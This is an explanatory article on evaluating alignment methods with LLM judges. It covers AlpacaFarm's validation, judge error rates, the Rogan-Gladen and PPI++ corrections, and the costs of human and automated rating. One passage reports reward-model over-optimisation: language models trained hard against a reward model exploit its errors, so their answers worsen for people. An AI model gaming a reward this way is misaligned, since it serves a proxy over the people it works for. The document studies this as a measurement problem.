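AlpacaFarm simulates human preference data with 13 automated raters, built from several OpenAI models and different prompts. For training, Dubois and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of human raters. They evaluated models with the same 13 raters but without the flips.

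Simulated raters gave PPO trained on simulated labels a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 36.7% for the SFT model. Human raters gave the two models 43% and 44%, so the 10-point gain in simulation did not appear in human ratings. PPO did beat the SFT model's human win rate when it was trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt (50%) or on human labels (55%).

Some recent work still uses the same judge to rank training answers and to decide the trained models' win rates. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), which studied how RLHF can amplify unwanted habits, used GPT-4.1 for both. The paper's main claim is about those habits rather than which method is better, but its rising win rates partly measure how well the models learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Using a different judge for evaluation reduces the problem, but doesn't remove it if the two judges have similar preferences.

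### What AlpacaFarm's validation found

Dubois and colleagues tested whether alignment methods developed in simulation would rank the same way with people. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 example answers, then applied several alignment methods to it. Automated raters supplied the preference data and judged the results in the simulated pipeline, while crowd workers did both in the human pipeline. The researchers also included existing models such as ChatGPT, for which the two pipelines differed only in evaluation.

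The win rates below are against Davinci003. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Expert iteration trains the model on answers chosen this way, and Binary FeedME trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair.

| System | Simulated pipeline | Human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
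| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 but disagreed about two pairs. People preferred the SFT model trained on 10,000 examples to the one trained on 52,000, but the simulated raters had the opposite preference. Both pipelines used the same two models, so the reversal came from the judging. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the reversal.

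People also ranked PPO slightly above ChatGPT, while the simulated raters put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. The PPO model that people rated was trained on human preferences, which may have contributed to the disagreement. ChatGPT was also told to keep its answers short, which probably made raters favor it less.

The validation also tested over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates what people want, so training a model harder against it can eventually make the model's answers worse. As Dubois and colleagues optimised their models more strongly, human win rates first rose and then fell. The 13 simulated raters, with random label flips in training, reproduced this decline. With a single GPT-4 prompt for both training labels and evaluation, the decline did not appear, and best-of-1024 scored much higher than PPO, although people preferred PPO.

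A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, yet a researcher who relied on it would have kept optimising for too long. Dubois and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 was more consistent than people. A single human verdict differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while GPT-4's did so only 10%. Human inconsistency makes the reward model's training data noisier, which gives a language model more errors to exploit.

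### Why a high rank correlation says little about close methods

A rank correlation is high when a judge orders most pairs correctly, and most pairs in AlpacaFarm were easy to order. Human win rates ranged from 6.5% to 69.8%, and any reasonable judge would put GPT-4 above a model with no fine-tuning.

For n systems, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Swapping two neighbours adds 2 to the sum of d². With ten systems, the two swaps in AlpacaFarm give 1 − 24/990 ≈ 0.98. If the simulated raters had swapped first and second, third and fourth, and so on down the list, they would have got all five of those close comparisons wrong, but the correlation would still have been 0.94.

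The correlation was also 0.94 among the six systems that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, with one swap between the two rankings. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation, but the human evaluation didn't include DPO, so AlpacaFarm's validation offers no direct evidence on whether its raters can tell the two methods apart.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, a 2026 study of systems that search documents before answering, also found that broad tiers of systems remained separate under different judging protocols, but the detailed ranking changed.

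### Why agreement between judges is not validation

Some papers check their judge against another model instead of against people. Hahm and colleagues supported the reliability of their GPT-4.1 judge by showing that its pairwise verdicts agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's (kappa = 0.77). Their human survey covered the preference labels used in training, not the win rates.

Two judges can agree closely and still both be wrong in the same direction. Suppose people prefer a new method's answers in 55 of 100 comparisons. Two judges both favor the baseline's longer answers, so each picks the new method only 40 times. If the judges disagree with each other on 10 comparisons, their agreement rate is 90% and their kappa is 0.79, but both wrongly rank the baseline higher.

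In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how researchers build preference data, Song (2026) says that combining several judges brings the result closer to what people want. This helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, as with majority votes among human raters. When they make the same mistakes, their agreement makes the result look more certain than it is.

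Panels can also be less accurate than their size suggests. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two human raters agreed on 266 comparisons, including ties. The panel of four model families matched their verdict on 57.1% of these, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict. The choice of panel members also changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel that balanced the families.

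A second judge is still useful for finding problems. If two judges choose different winners, at least one of them disagrees with people, and the result depends on which judge the researchers use.

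## Can a small set of human ratings correct a judge's win rate?

A small set of human ratings can remove most of the bias from a judge's win rate. But when two methods are similar in quality, the corrected win rate is rarely much more precise than an estimate from the human ratings alone. Both results follow from how the judge's errors affect its win rate.

### How a judge's errors change its win rate

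Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that always picks a winner. Its sensitivity, q₁, is how often it picks the new method when a person does. Its specificity, q₀, is how often it picks the baseline when a person does.

Let π be the human win rate, the share of comparisons in which a person prefers the new method. The judge can pick the new method in two ways. It can agree with a person who prefers the new method, which happens in a share πq₁ of comparisons, or it can contradict a person who prefers the baseline, which happens in a share (1 − π)(1 − q₀). Its expected win rate is therefore

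$$p = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + J\pi, \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

J, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. If nobody preferred the new method, the judge would still pick it in a fraction 1 − q₀ of comparisons. Each percentage point of human win rate then adds J percentage points to the judge's win rate.

The DPO study's published figures are enough to calculate both error rates. Raters chose DPO's summary over PPO's in 58% of judgments. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose DPO's in 47% and agreed with the raters in 70%. These percentages imply that the raters and GPT-4 both chose DPO's summary in 37.5% of judgments and both chose PPO's in 32.5%. GPT-4's sensitivity is therefore 37.5/58 ≈ 0.65 and its specificity is 32.5/42 ≈ 0.77. The same calculation for the concise prompt gives 0.68 and 0.65.

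| | Simple prompt | Concise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (q₁) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Specificity (q₀) | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| J | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4's win rate for DPO if people were evenly split | 44% | 51% |
| Human win rate at which GPT-4 would reach 50% | 65% | 46% |

The last row explains why GPT-4 favoured different methods under the two prompts. With the simple prompt, it agreed with people more often when they preferred PPO than when they preferred DPO, so people would have had to prefer DPO 65% of the time for GPT-4 to rate the two methods equal. With the concise prompt, 46% would have been enough. The raters preferred DPO 58% of the time, so GPT-4 favoured PPO with the simple prompt and DPO with the concise one.

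The simple prompt still has the higher J, so its verdicts carried more information about the raters' choices, even though its errors were mostly in one direction. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for this bias but cannot recover information that is missing from a low-J judge's verdicts.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for π gives a way to recover the human win rate from the judge's:

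$$\hat\pi_{RG} = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}$$

The hats mark estimates from data. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to automated judges. The researchers first estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, which is a set of comparisons labelled by both people and the judge. They then calculate p̂ from the judge's labels on a much larger set of comparisons that people haven't labelled.

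Suppose GPT-4, with the simple prompt, judged 2,000 new pairs and picked DPO in 47% of them. The corrected win rate would be (0.47 − 0.226)/0.420 ≈ 58%. If it had picked DPO in 50%, the corrected win rate would be 65%. A 3-point change in the judge's win rate changes the estimate by 7 points because the formula divides by J, which is 0.420 here. Dividing by J undoes the judge's tendency to shrink differences, but it also magnifies random errors.

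The variance of the estimate shows where those errors come from. With n new comparisons for the judge, and a calibration set in which people preferred the new method m₁ times and the baseline m₀ times, it is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi_{RG}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty from which new comparisons the judge happened to see. More automated judging reduces it and can make it negligible. The second term is the uncertainty about specificity, which matters more when people prefer the baseline more often. The third is the uncertainty about sensitivity, which matters more when they prefer the new method more often. Only more human labels reduce these two. Because of the factor in front of the brackets, halving J quadruples the variance if the terms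 inside stay the same.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged items and 200 calibration labels. A 95% interval that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the errors canceled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

They then estimated six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the calibration set. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

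That imprecision can make the corrected ranking less accurate than the raw one. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, its raw win rates never ranked the six models in the same order as people's votes, while the corrected win rates did so in 37 of 100 random splits of the data. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the raw win rates matched people's order in 86 splits, and the corrected ones matched it in 46. With 40% of the votes in the calibration set, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, increasing the number of matching splits from 61 to 75.

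### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) works in the opposite direction. It starts from the human win rate in the rated comparisons and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which comparisons people rated. If the judge picks the new method more often in the unrated comparisons than in the rated ones, the rated sample was probably a little unfavourable to the new method, and the estimate should go up:

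$$\hat\pi_{PPI} = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{rated}})$$

Here Ȳ is the human win rate in the rated comparisons, p̂_rated is the judge's win rate in the same comparisons, and p̂_new is its win rate in the unrated ones. A judge that favours long answers will favour them in both sets, so its bias cancels when we subtract.

The weight λ controls how far to trust the judge. The original version of the method set λ to 1, which can make the estimate worse than the ratings alone if the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, derived the weight that minimises the variance. With m rated and n unrated comparisons, it is

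$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{rating}, \text{verdict})}{(1 + m/n)\,\text{Var}(\text{verdict})}$$

The covariance measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the ratings. If they are unrelated, λ* is 0 and the estimate is simply the human win rate. In large samples, PPI++ is therefore never less precise than the ratings alone. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi_{PPI++}) = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{m}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1+m/n}\right)$$

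where ρ is the correlation between ratings and verdicts. The fraction outside the brackets is the variance of the ratings alone, so the judge can remove at most a share ρ² of it, however many comparisons it makes.

For the simple prompt in the DPO study, with 272 ratings and 2,000 new pairs, λ* is about 0.36. If GPT-4 picked DPO in 47% of the rated pairs and 45% of the new ones, the estimate would fall from 58% to 58 + 0.36 × (45 − 47) ≈ 57.3%.

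### What GPT-4 could have added to the DPO study

Suppose a researcher used all 272 ratings as a calibration set and had GPT-4 judge 2,000 new pairs of summaries. The table gives the standard error of each estimate of DPO's win rate over PPO. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

| Estimate | Simple prompt | Concise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 1.1 points, but biased by −11 | 1.1 points, but biased by −4 |
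| Ratings alone | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 7.1 points | 9.1 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 3.4 points | 3.6 points |
| PPI++ | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less than half as precise as an estimate from the human ratings alone. With the simple prompt, its 95% interval would run from about 44% to 72%, compared with 52% to 64% for the ratings. The method uses the ratings only to estimate how often GPT-4 errs and does not use the 58% share that favoured DPO. Having GPT-4 judge more pairs would barely help, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 6.5 points.

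With unlimited judging and a randomly drawn calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen variance is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance of the ratings alone, so the method is more precise than the ratings alone only if ρ² is above one half. For the simple prompt, ρ is about 0.42 and ρ² about 0.17. The variance is 4.8 times as large, and the researcher would need about 1,300 ratings with this method to match the precision of the original 272 alone.

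PPI++ improves only slightly on the human ratings alone. With unlimited judging, it would cut the variance by 17% under the simple prompt, as much as about 57 extra ratings would, and by 11% under the concise prompt, as much as about 34 would. The simple prompt would therefore have been slightly more useful after correction, even though it picked the wrong winner.

Lee and colleagues looked for judges good enough for the Rogan-Gladen method to estimate win rates better than the human ratings alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when people are evenly split, and higher otherwise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B qualified, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini qualified when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval. How easily a judge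 can tell the answers apart seems to matter as much as its general ability.

### How many ratings can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. Their proof covers yes-or-no verdicts, ratings of randomly chosen items, and methods that treat the judge as a black box. Under these conditions, adding a judge to a set of human ratings improves precision by at most as much as collecting 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many ratings.

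Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it assesses succeeds at its task. For such a judge, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the ratings. Intuitively, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does, so its verdicts can't closely track the model's few failures.

That condition suits tests with right answers better than it suits win rates. Two good methods will each win about half of their comparisons, and most judges agree with people more often than that. In the DPO study, GPT-4's agreement was 70% and DPO's win rate 58%, so the theorem doesn't apply. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still does. When people are evenly split and the judge's errors are balanced, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives these limits:

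| Agreement with individual ratings | Most that 100 ratings can be worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 110 ratings |
| 70% | 119 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |

GPT-4 typically agrees with human raters about 70% of the time when it compares closely matched models, so a researcher comparing two good methods can expect adding a judge to help about as much as collecting a fifth more human ratings.

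Experiments gave similar results. On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using GPT-4 as the judge could at best nearly double the effective number of human labels for some models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the limit exceeded a doubling only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's probabilities helped a little. Earlier studies that applied prediction-powered inference to language models rarely gained more than the equivalent of 50% extra labels.

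A judge that often agrees with human raters can still have a large bias, or do little to reduce the number of human ratings needed. Suppose humans prefer the new method in 95% of comparisons, and a judge picks it at random 95% of the time. The judge will agree with humans on about 90% of comparisons and its win rate will be exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about any particular comparison. Bias can also be large, since a judge with 85% agreement can have a win rate that is off by 15 points. If the errors go in opposite directions for two models, the judge could rank them in the wrong order even when their true win rates differ by almost 30 points.

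Dorner and colleagues also showed how a good judge can penalise improvement. They took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU and created fictional, better models by replacing some wrong answers with right ones. They then scored the models against the answers of GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right. A better model lost a point whenever the wrong answer it corrected was one GPT-4 had also given. This scoring badly disturbed the ranking of the models.

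These limits have exceptions. Judging can be much easier than doing the task, as when a judge only has to check whether an answer follows a required format. A developer may also have enough data to train a specialised judge. Finally, weaker models still need evaluating, and a stronger judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more in those cases.

### What the corrections assume

The standard errors above treat the 272 ratings as independent, although many share a pair or a rater. Allowing for repeated pairs raises the standard error of the estimate from ratings alone from 3.0 to about 3.4 points, and differences between raters would raise it further. The standard errors of the corrected estimates need the same adjustment. One solution is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and measures how much the estimate varies across them. The researcher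 should draw whole posts or whole raters, with all their judgments, instead of single judgments.

PPI++ also assumes that the human-rated comparisons are a random sample of the kind the judge will score. If people rate only short posts and the judge also scores long ones, the difference between the judge's win rates on the two sets will be due partly to the different posts and partly to chance.

Both methods treat a single rater's choice as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that the researchers have settled any disagreement by a fixed rule. This is unrealistic for preferences, but it matters less if the aim is to estimate how often a randomly chosen person prefers the new method, because one randomly chosen person's answer is then a fair sample.

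However, the error rates become harder to interpret because they mix the judge's mistakes with ordinary differences in taste. If we treat one Stanford volunteer as the "judge" of another, J is 0.28, lower than GPT-4's with either prompt.

Disagreement between people also limits how much any judge could help. Even a perfect judge that knew exactly what share of people would prefer each summary could not predict how a particular volunteer would vote. With a kappa of 0.28 between raters, this judge could cut the variance of the human win rate by only about 28%, making 272 ratings as informative as about 378 without a judge. That kappa is imprecise, so the true limit could be well above or below this, but a better model than GPT-4 would not have improved the estimate much.

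PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than the human ratings alone only in large samples, where the data determine λ accurately. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse when there are very few labels. The paper's software, evalstats, does not report statistics for a judge with fewer than 15 human-labelled items. Fifteen items are enough to run the calculation but far too few to detect a lead of a few points.

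### Why error rates from one comparison may not fit another

Researchers who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity will want to reuse them, for example to avoid collecting new ratings for every weekly version of a model. The DPO study shows that this is risky, because it has human ratings for three comparisons with the same judge, opponent and kind of post. The table uses the concise prompt, and its last column corrects GPT-4's win rate in each row with the error rates from the DPO comparison.

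| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raters' win rate | Corrected with DPO's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.65 | 58% | 58% |
| SFT | 0.63 | 0.91 | 43% | −8% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 17% | −67% |

The correction can give an impossible negative win rate because it assumes that a judge with a specificity of 0.65 will pick PPO's opponent at least 35% of the time, even if people never do. GPT-4 picked the SFT model's summaries only 32% of the time and those of PPO at temperature 1 only 12% of the time. Its specificity must have been higher in those comparisons, probably because PPO's advantage at temperature 0 was easier to see. With the simple prompt, the corrected win rate for SFT would be 10%. This is 33 points too low, but the researcher would have no sign of the error because a 10% win rate is possible.

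Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when two models share one calibration set. Let π_A and π_B be the true scores of the models, which could be win rates against a baseline or shares of correct answers. If the judge treats both models alike, the estimated difference is

$$\hat\pi_A - \hat\pi_B = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\hat J}$$

If it doesn't, and the labels come from model B, the estimate for model A will be wrong by about

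$$\frac{\pi_A\,(q_{1A} - q_{1B}) - (1-\pi_A)(q_{0A} - q_{0B})}{J_B}$$

Any difference in how the judge treats the two models biases the comparison, and dividing by J makes that bias larger. More data will narrow the interval around the estimate but won't remove the bias.

Fiedler first ran simulations in which one model was truly 5 points better than the other and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal. When J differed by only 0.05 between the models, the 95% intervals from shared calibration missed the true difference too often at moderate values of J, and missed it more often as J fell. In a second set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and progressively higher for the other. When the gap in J reached 0.3, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the judge's raw difference. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, produced intervals with close to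 95% coverage in the first set and remained comparatively stable in the second.

The same thing happened with real models. Fiedler had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with a known answer key. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma 3 was correct 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 percentage points. The table shows the estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

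| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Shared calibration turned Gemma 3's true lead into a large and apparently certain lead for Qwen. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With Qwen's error rates, the correction formula treated nearly all of Gemma's rejected answers as wrong. The bias formula predicts that this would lower Gemma's score by about 46 points, which is most of the actual 52-point error.

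Using separate labels removed the false certainty, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead but overestimated its lead. Doubling the number of labels for PPI++ narrowed its intervals without moving the estimates much, so both intervals then excluded the true value. With judges this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so a calibration sample that happened to favour Gemma would explain the error.

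Fiedler recommends that researchers estimate J separately for each model before sharing any labels, and report the difference with its interval. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where Mistral Large as the judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference was well away from zero.

A reassuring result is much less informative. In mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference included zero with both judges. Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but shared calibration put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ put Qwen ahead by less than 1 point, and its intervals included a tie.

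The difference in J can also miss a serious mismatch altogether. In the DPO study, J was 0.34 for DPO and 0.35 for PPO at temperature 1, although both sensitivity and specificity differed by more than 0.25. The two differences nearly cancelled in J, but not in the corrected win rate. Fiedler's checklist also asks for sensitivity and specificity themselves, and for a win rate these matter more than their sum. The rest of the checklist covers what the paper should state:

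- whether the reported figures are raw or corrected, and by which estimator
- the size of the calibration set, and whether the models shared it
- which sources of uncertainty the intervals include
- for comparisons, whether the analysis kept both models' answers to the same prompt together.

If the diagnostics look bad, Fiedler advises researchers to weaken the claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

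### Why researchers disagree about the best estimator

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen method, although they acknowledge that it can have higher variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) recommends PPI methods instead. It proves that even ordinary PPI has strictly lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that its proposed estimator is equivalent to PPI++ for yes-or-no outcomes. Fiedler also found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested.

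The disagreement is about what stays the same between the calibration set and the comparisons the judge will assess, not about the mathematics. Rogan-Gladen requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, but allows the human win rate to change. PPI requires the average difference between the human ratings and the judge's verdicts to stay the same, and that difference usually depends on the human win rate.

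The judge in Lee and colleagues' simulations has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose people prefer the new method in 25% of the calibration comparisons but in 50% of the new ones. The judge overstates the win rate by 20 points in the calibration set and by 10 points in the new comparisons. PPI with λ = 1 subtracts the full 20 points and gives 40%. Rogan-Gladen gives 50%, which is correct. It does well here because it ignores the human win rate in the calibration set, but this also makes it do badly when that win rate is relevant.

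Lee and colleagues argue that this kind of change is common because human labels are expensive, so researchers often collect them once, in advance, while new data keep arriving. That is a good reason to avoid PPI with an old calibration set. But the DPO ratings and Fiedler's results suggest that a judge's sensitivity and specificity often change too when the models do. Lee and colleagues accept that this could happen if, for example, length or style affects the judge differently in the two datasets. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, which would help with known biases but require more labels in each group.

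*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and these rates can vary between groups of outputs. None of these methods removes the need for human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented, so each judge and task needs at least a few trusted labels.

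PPI++ is fairly clearly the better choice for a paper that compares two alignment methods. The researchers have both models' answers, so they can ask people to rate a random sample of the pairs that the judge assesses. The calibration set then matches the full set of pairs by design, which removes the main argument for Rogan-Gladen, and PPI++ makes better use of the ratings. If the paper also compares a third method, that comparison needs its own ratings.

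## What do human ratings and automated judging cost?

A crowd worker's comparison of two answers costs about 30 cents, while a comparison by a current model that reasons before it answers costs between 0.1 and 9 cents. The gap narrows when researchers want to know which of two similar methods people prefer, because an automated judge that often disagrees with people needs many more comparisons to detect the same lead.

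### Why AlpacaFarm reports savings of 25, 45 and 50 times

In 2023 Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.25 per comparison. The median worker earned $21 an hour, which implies about 43 seconds per comparison. The total cost was $300 per 1,000 comparisons, or $242 to test one model on 805 prompts. That total is 5 cents per comparison more than the workers' pay, which matches the 20% fee listed in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*.

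The paper's 13 automated raters cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons when they evaluated models, 25 times less than human raters. For training data they cost $6, or 50 times less, because Dubois and colleagues had to buy only half as many labels. To add the random label flips, the researchers replaced the other half with coin flips, which match the original label half the time and so change a quarter of all labels.

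The abstract gives a 45-fold saving but doesn't show the calculation. A saving that large would put the cost at about $6.70 per 1,000 comparisons, so it is probably a slightly different estimate of the cost of training labels. The relevant figure for evaluating a finished model is a 25-fold saving.

### What one automated comparison costs

AI companies charge by the token, with one rate for text the model reads (input) and a higher rate for text it writes (output). Reasoning before the answer counts as output. OpenAI generally charges the same rates at every reasoning level, so longer reasoning costs more only because it uses more tokens.

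Suppose a judge compares two summaries of a Reddit post. The instructions, the post and the summaries come to 600 tokens, or about 450 words, and the judge writes a 50-token verdict. The version of GPT-4 that Rafailov and colleagues used cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI. One comparison therefore cost about 2.1 cents, or 4.2 cents if the judge saw the summaries in both orders.

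AlpacaFarm's automated judging cost less, about 1.2 cents per comparison. Eight of its 13 raters used models cheaper than GPT-4, and the GPT-4 raters could judge five comparisons in one prompt that included the worked examples only once.

The next table applies the same calculation to current models. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, an earlier OpenAI price list for GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's *Pricing*, all from autumn 2026. The last two columns give the cost of judging one pair in both orders, the first with only the short verdict and the second with 950 tokens of reasoning added.

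| Judge | Input / output, per million tokens | Verdict only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 / $60 | 4.2¢ | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 1.4¢ | 9.0¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.7¢ | 4.5¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.3¢ | 2.2¢ |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02¢ | 0.1¢ |

GPT-6.2 Astra costs less per token than GPT-4 did, but with reasoning each comparison costs about twice as much. Most of that cost comes from the reasoning, whose length is assumed here. Longer answers add less. Comparing two 500-token chat replies instead of two 50-token summaries would add about 1.4 cents per comparison.

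Researchers pay less for automated judging if they can wait for the results. Anthropic halves its prices for requests sent in batches. For eligible background requests to Astra and Sol, OpenAI takes 30% off if the customer accepts a two-hour completion window and 40% off if the window is eight hours.

### What crowd workers cost now

Nobody can repeat AlpacaFarm's human study on the same platform, because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. On Prolific, researchers must pay participants at least $8 an hour, and the platform recommends at least $12. Prolific adds a fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits and about 42.9% for companies (*What is your pricing?*). At $12 an hour and one minute per comparison, a rating costs a university 27 cents and a company 29 cents, so 30 cents is still a realistic price for simple comparisons.

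A careful study costs more, because researchers also pay raters to read instructions and answer check questions. In the worked protocol for comparing DPO with PPO, 72 raters each judged ten pairs, plus four more pairs as attention checks. If each pair takes a minute and a half and everything else takes four minutes, a rater works for 25 minutes. At $12 an hour, each rater costs a university $6.67 with the fee, or $480 for all 72. The study yields 720 usable judgments, so each costs about 67 cents.

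### What clinicians cost in a study from Rwanda

Expert rates are harder to find. Prolific offers a managed service that includes finding experts, but it prices each project individually (*Get expert human feedback, fast*). The clearest recent figures come from *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), which studied answers to medical questions from community health workers in Rwanda.

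The human evaluation used 524 randomly drawn query-response pairs. Six Rwandan clinicians worked in two groups of three. In each group, two clinicians independently scored the answers on 11 five-point scales, such as accuracy, possible harm and understanding of the local context. The third clinician then led them in discussing any scores more than one point apart. Five automated judges scored the same answers, using the same criteria and four examples of human scores.

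The clinicians received about $9.17 per response. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.1, cost about 12 cents, 75 times less. It was also the most accurate judge, but its scores matched the clinicians' on only 4 of the 11 criteria. A match required a 95% probability that the judge's expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best panel of judges matched on 5 criteria, even though Williams and colleagues had chosen its weights to fit the clinicians' scores. Nearly every judge gave perfect marks for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw problems in some answers.

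The total human cost is unclear because the paper describes 524 query-response pairs but also reports that clinicians scored six answers to each query and mentions about 3,000 responses. If the $9.17 fee covered one response, the total for 3,144 responses would be about $28,800. If it covered all six answers to a query, the total would be about $4,800, and the saving per response would fall from 75-fold to between 12- and 13-fold.

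A judge can be useful for comparing methods even if its scores agree poorly with human scores. If it gives every answer half a point too much, it can still rank two models correctly. But a bias toward certain kinds of answer won't cancel out. When an answer's length increased by one standard deviation, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 among the clinicians and 2.6 for Claude. So Claude, the judge that best matched the clinicians, could still favour a method that only made answers longer.

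### What it costs to detect a lead

The total cost of detecting a difference matters more than the price of each label. At 30 cents per label, detecting a true win rate of 55% takes 783 comparisons and costs about $235, while detecting one of 52% takes 4,900 and costs about $1,470. A design effect of 1.25, as in the DPO study, would raise these costs to about $294 and $1,840.

If an automated judge agrees with people 70% of the time and its errors are balanced, a human win rate of 55% shrinks to 52% under the judge. Detecting that smaller lead takes 4,900 comparisons, whereas human raters need 783. The table gives the cost of an 80% chance of detecting each lead. It assumes that both judges agree with people 70% of the time, write out their reasoning, and see each pair in both orders.

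| True win rate | Crowd workers at 30¢ | Clinicians at $9.17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $58 | $1,780 | $27 | $110 |
| 58% | $92 | $2,800 | $43 | $170 |
| 55% | $235 | $7,180 | $110 | $440 |
| 52% | $1,470 | $44,900 | $690 | $2,740 |

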